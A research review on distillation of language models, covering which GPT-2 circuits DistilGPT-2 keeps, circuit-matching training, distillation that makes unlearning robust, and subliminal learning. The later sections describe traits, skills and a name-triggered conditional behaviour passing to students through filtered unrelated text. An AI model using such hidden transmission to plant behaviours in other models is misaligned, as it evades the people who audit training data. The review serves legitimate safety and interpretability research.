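DistilGPT-2 has six layers and 82 million parameters, while GPT-2 small has twelve layers and 124 million. Its developers copied every other layer of GPT-2, then trained the smaller model with a mix of distillation loss and ordinary next-token loss. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) looked for two known GPT-2 circuits in DistilGPT-2.

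One of these circuits performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of supplying the name that occurs only once in the prompt. GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one on 94.8% of 1,000 prompts, but its student, DistilGPT-2, did so on only 35.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the student was biased towards the wrong name. Layer 9 of GPT-2 raised the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's by 2.74, whereas no layer of DistilGPT-2 raised it by more than 0.02. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the student may rank names higher if they occur more often, but they did not test this.

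The other circuit performs the greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Early heads in GPT-2 pick up the starting year, and components in the last layers raise the probability of larger endings. DistilGPT-2 got 87.3% of the prompts right, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2, and gave the valid endings a total probability of 0.750, compared with 0.855. In GPT-2, head 1 of layer 9 attends to the last two digits of the starting year. Head 1 of layer 4 in DistilGPT-2 has almost the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945.

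Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's six layers, and that distillation moved the comparison head to a new place. A simpler explanation is that the head was copied from the teacher. Haskins and Adams matched the two models' heads by function on a different task, continuing a sequence of numerals. Heads in GPT-2's layers 4, 7 and 9 corresponded to heads in the student's layers 2, 3 and 4, and each had the same number within its layer as its counterpart. If distillation had rebuilt the three heads at random positions among the twelve in each layer, the chance of all three numbers matching would be 1 in 1,728. The student probably started with copies of these heads and kept them.

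If GPT-2's layer 9 did become the student's layer 4, the student also started with two of the three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. It still lost the IOI circuit. The name movers depend on signals from heads in layers 5 to 8. Copying every other layer would have removed some of those heads, and distillation evidently did not replace them.

Haskins and Adams also tested BERT and its student DistilBERT, which has six layers, half as many as BERT. DistilBERT can still do the task, so depth alone can't explain the loss either. The table shows how many logits higher the right answer scores than a wrong one, on average. In the number tasks, the wrong answer is the last number already given.

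| Task | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next numeral | 6.11 | 3.75 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| Next number word | 3.81 | −1.64 | −0.13 | −1.31 |
| IOI | 3.26 | −0.29 | 5.27 | 3.69 |

DistilGPT-2 can continue a counting sequence written in digits, but when the numbers are written as words, it tends to repeat the last one. Its teacher, GPT-2, does both well, so the student has lost something the teacher used.

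DistilGPT-2 doesn't match its teacher closely in general, though. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text is 49.3, compared with 33.0 for GPT-2, an extra loss of 0.40 nats per token. This 50% rise in perplexity is a clear sign that the student has lost a lot, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that perplexity can't reveal the loss of a circuit. We can therefore learn little from comparing these two models about which circuits disappear when a student comes close to its teacher.

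Some of their tests of the remaining circuits are also incomplete. They checked whether the student's early heads still helped with IOI by testing heads with the same layer and head numbers as those in GPT-2's circuit, even though the student's layer 2 seems to come from GPT-2's layer 4. For greater-than, they acknowledge that they matched the comparison head without tracing the whole chain from the starting year to the output.

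### Fewer components, each with a larger effect

On the numeral task, Haskins and Adams worked out what the main heads of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 do, then ablated them one at a time. The table shows the share of the correct answer's lead that each ablation removed, with the approximate loss in logits in brackets.

| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | 28% (1.7) | No such head |
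| Detects the numerals | 33% (2.0) | 88% (3.3) |
| Carries them to the end of the text | 42% (2.5) | 73% (2.7) |
| Finds the next numeral | 35% (2.1) | 78% (2.9) |

Removing the head that carries the numerals reduces the lead by almost the same number of logits in the teacher and the student. The student looks more fragile in percentage terms partly because its lead was smaller before the removal.

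Some of the student's other changes also suggest that distillation removed redundancy. One MLP in the student resembles two neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 that help to produce the next numeral, so it may perform the functions of both. The student also has no counterpart to an MLP that pushed GPT-2 slightly towards repeating the last numeral. But distillation can discard useful parts too. The student lost the head that detects repeated items, and GPT-2 loses 28% of its lead without that head.

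Haskins and Adams then ablated every head and MLP, one at a time, in three pairs of models. The third pair is Llama 3.1 8B and Nvidia's pruned and distilled version of it, which has half as many layers.

| Teacher and student | Average loss of lead in teacher | Average loss of lead in student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and half-depth version | 0.8% | 2.2% |

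They conclude that students rely more heavily on individual components because they have fewer backups. However, each student has half as many components as its teacher, so the same total effect spread across them would double the average per component, to 6.1%, 12.5% and 1.7%. The last two values lie within the students' 95% confidence intervals, and the first is just below its interval. The results therefore show greater reliance on each component but only weak evidence that the students lost backups. Measuring that loss would require checking how the remaining components respond to each ablation.

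The Llama pair fits the redundancy explanation best. Haskins and Adams report that 0.95% of the teacher's components and 2.27% of the student's each lowered the lead by more than 10% on the numeral task when ablated. Counting heads and MLPs, that is ten of the teacher's 1,056 components and twelve of the student's 528. On short factual questions, the numbers are seven and ten. So the student has about as many individually important components as its teacher and far fewer unimportant ones. But before instruction tuning, this student did much worse than its teacher on school mathematics, so some of the missing components mattered for other tasks.

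Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how similarly two models compute. It pairs each teacher component with the most similar one in the student and averages

similarity × (1 − difference in influence),

where a component's influence is the damage from ablating it, relative to the most damaging ablation in the same model. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.95 on numerals and 0.94 on number words, even though the student fails with words. Most components have little influence in either model, so they add to the score whenever their outputs are similar. A high score thus doesn't show that the student has kept the few components on which the task depends.

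### Training a student to match chosen heads

*Circuit Distillation* supplements the usual training with a reward for matching particular heads inside the teacher. The teacher was Llama 3 8B, and the students were the 3B and 1B versions. The researchers used two tasks for which earlier work had identified circuits. In one, the model reads which object is in which box, then names the contents of a box. In the other, it says where a character believes an object is after someone has moved it without the character seeing.

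A teacher's head and a student's head can have outputs of different sizes, so the method compares them indirectly. It runs both on the same batch of prompts and measures how similar each head's output is for every pair of prompts. A score called centred kernel alignment (CKA) then compares the two sets of similarities. It is 1 if both heads treat the same prompts as alike and 0 if their patterns are unrelated. The student minimises

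task loss + λ × sum of (1 − CKA) over the paired heads,

where λ sets the weight of the matching term. In the table, the task loss trains the student on the teacher's answers. The last four rows update only the circuit heads, which make up 11–15% of the student's heads.

| Training | Boxes, 3B | Boxes, 1B | Beliefs, 3B | Beliefs, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 68% | 58% | 55% |
| Answers, all weights | 78% | 75% | 63% | 60% |
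| Answers, circuit heads only | 77% | 73% | 62% | 59% |
| Answers and whole layers | 79% | 74% | 63% | 59% |
| Answers and matched heads | 82% | 77% | 65% | 64% |
| Answers and random pairs of heads | 63% | 58% | 49% | 49% |

The teacher scored 85% on the boxes task and 76% on the beliefs task. Matching heads worked best in every column, and matching random pairs left the students performing worse than before training.

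The researchers also checked whether the smaller student had learned to track boxes the way its teacher does. Training on answers alone raised its accuracy from 68% to 73% but made its heads only slightly more similar to the teacher's, with the average CKA between paired heads rising from 0.37 to 0.41. Adding the matching term raised CKA to 0.71. The term rewards higher CKA, so two independent measurements are more informative. With the term, the attention that three key heads gave to the right object rose from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 after training on answers alone. The rank correlation between the importance of the student's heads and that of their teacher counterparts rose from 0.18 to 0.55 with the term and to 0.27 without it.

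The researchers acknowledge that the pairing rule is rough. It is meant to pair heads of similar importance, but it measures the drop in both models' scores from the student's baseline. If removing a head lowers the larger student's score from 72% to 71%, the rule pairs it with a teacher head whose removal also leaves 71%, a 14-point loss for the teacher. The method also needs a known circuit and a student that can already partly do the task. It shows that one can transfer a mechanism deliberately, and that training on answers mostly does not transfer it.

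### Abilities that a teacher no longer shows

A teacher can also have abilities that don't appear in its outputs. Unlearning, for example, trains a model to stop showing an unwanted ability, but a little fine-tuning often brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) tested whether distillation passes these suppressed abilities on to the student.

They trained a model with 100 million parameters on one billion tokens of English and one billion of Korean, planning to remove its knowledge of Korean afterward. They also trained an "oracle" with the same architecture on only the English text. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a model with random initial weights, to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages. Both students' outputs came very close to the oracle's.

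When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly. The student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never seen Korean. The two students behaved almost identically before the fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from what remained in their weights. The same pattern appeared when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

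In practice, no oracle is available, because making one requires filtering all the training data. Lee and colleagues therefore used three existing unlearning methods to suppress a model's Korean ability, then distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized one with the same architecture. The new models relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the original training data.

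The quality of the teacher affects the student. In the arithmetic experiment, the best method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another method left the teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from it resisted relearning less well. *DUET* (2026) found that distilling all the behaviour of a teacher damaged by excessive unlearning produced a student that unlearned poorly and lost a lot of general knowledge.

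Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partly damaged copy of the suppressed teacher as the student. Its starting weights are

(1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random weights.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each student weight starts as 40% of the teacher's weight plus noise at 6% of the usual initialization scale. A larger α slowed relearning but required more distillation to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained on filtered data, and training it took 60–80% as much computation.

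The result was less impressive when Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. Relearning slowed, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88 points on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance. The researchers suspect that they distilled too briefly, on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

The students that started from random weights had as many parameters as their teachers, so compression does not explain why they lacked Korean. They never learned it because the teachers' outputs no longer demonstrated it. Distillation can therefore fail to transfer an ability whether or not the components that support it are redundant.

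### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues reported an apparent exception in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment, in which researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train the student, a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

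The theoretical explanation by Cloud and colleagues depends on a shared starting point. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any text, the teacher's outputs shift by about JΔ, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes one training step towards those outputs, with squared error as the loss, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

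Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The step can therefore bring the student closer to the teacher's weights even if the text is unrelated to the trait. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different weights, because its J is different. The argument covers small changes to the weights, so it doesn't apply when the teacher's trait comes from a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation for that case, in which the student learns to add a fixed vector to its activations that has a similar effect to the teacher's prompt.

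Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained the students with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Transfer was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in 13% with an empty prompt.

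Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict part of this in a later study, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found transfer in the small model Pythia 160M even when they trained all its weights. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table shows how often the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student trained on neutral numbers did, and the median gain in probability when this happened.

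| Teacher and student | Runs above all controls | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it was far stronger between copies of the same trained model. The gains between different models were small, and in Pythia the largest gains often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57–80%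 of its answers, while a Llama model did so in a few per cent.

The frequencies of the teacher's numbers explain some of the transfer. When Tang and colleagues replaced those numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference. The OLMo students acquired only 5–36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more in OLMo.

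With soft labels, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But soft labels include the teacher's probabilities for animal names even when the text never mentions an animal. Removing those names from the loss greatly reduced transfer and almost eliminated it from Pythia 160M to the 410M model. Much of what passes between different models this way is therefore visible in the teacher's probabilities for animal names.

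### Hidden abilities and shared weights

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unrelated text can transmit skills as well as preferences simple enough to produce with a prompt, such as a preference for cats. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to count letters in a string of words, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. The trained model then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed anything about letters or spelling. A copy of the original model trained on these answers reached 59.8% on letter counting. In a version of the experiment with weaker transfer, the student reached 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

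They also taught a teacher to reproduce the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill the original model could not have had. The teacher's answers explained 92% of the variance in the network's outputs. Those of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities (soft labels) for unrelated text explained 38%, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. Those of a student trained only on the words the teacher generated explained none, although this student learned to answer with four integers. The skill's transfer therefore depended on the extra information in soft labels.

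A student can pick up even behaviour that its teacher shows only under a certain condition. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on number sequences generated by this teacher answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, and never on prompts with men's names or no names.

Letter counting did not pass to a different model. A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, even though direct training could raise its accuracy to 80.9%. Similarly, in the unlearning experiments, students with random starting weights did not acquire the suppressed Korean. However, the teachers in *Beyond Owls* could use the skill when asked, while Lee and colleagues had trained theirs not to show it. The experiments therefore don't show whether a suppressed ability can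 pass to a copy that never had it.

The distinction matters for students made by pruning because they start with many of their teacher's weights. They may keep part of a suppressed ability in those weights, as the lightly damaged copies did, and may be more open to subliminal learning than a new model. Researchers could test this by suppressing an ability in a large model, distilling that model into a pruned copy and into a randomly initialised model of the same shape, and comparing how quickly the two students relearn the ability.
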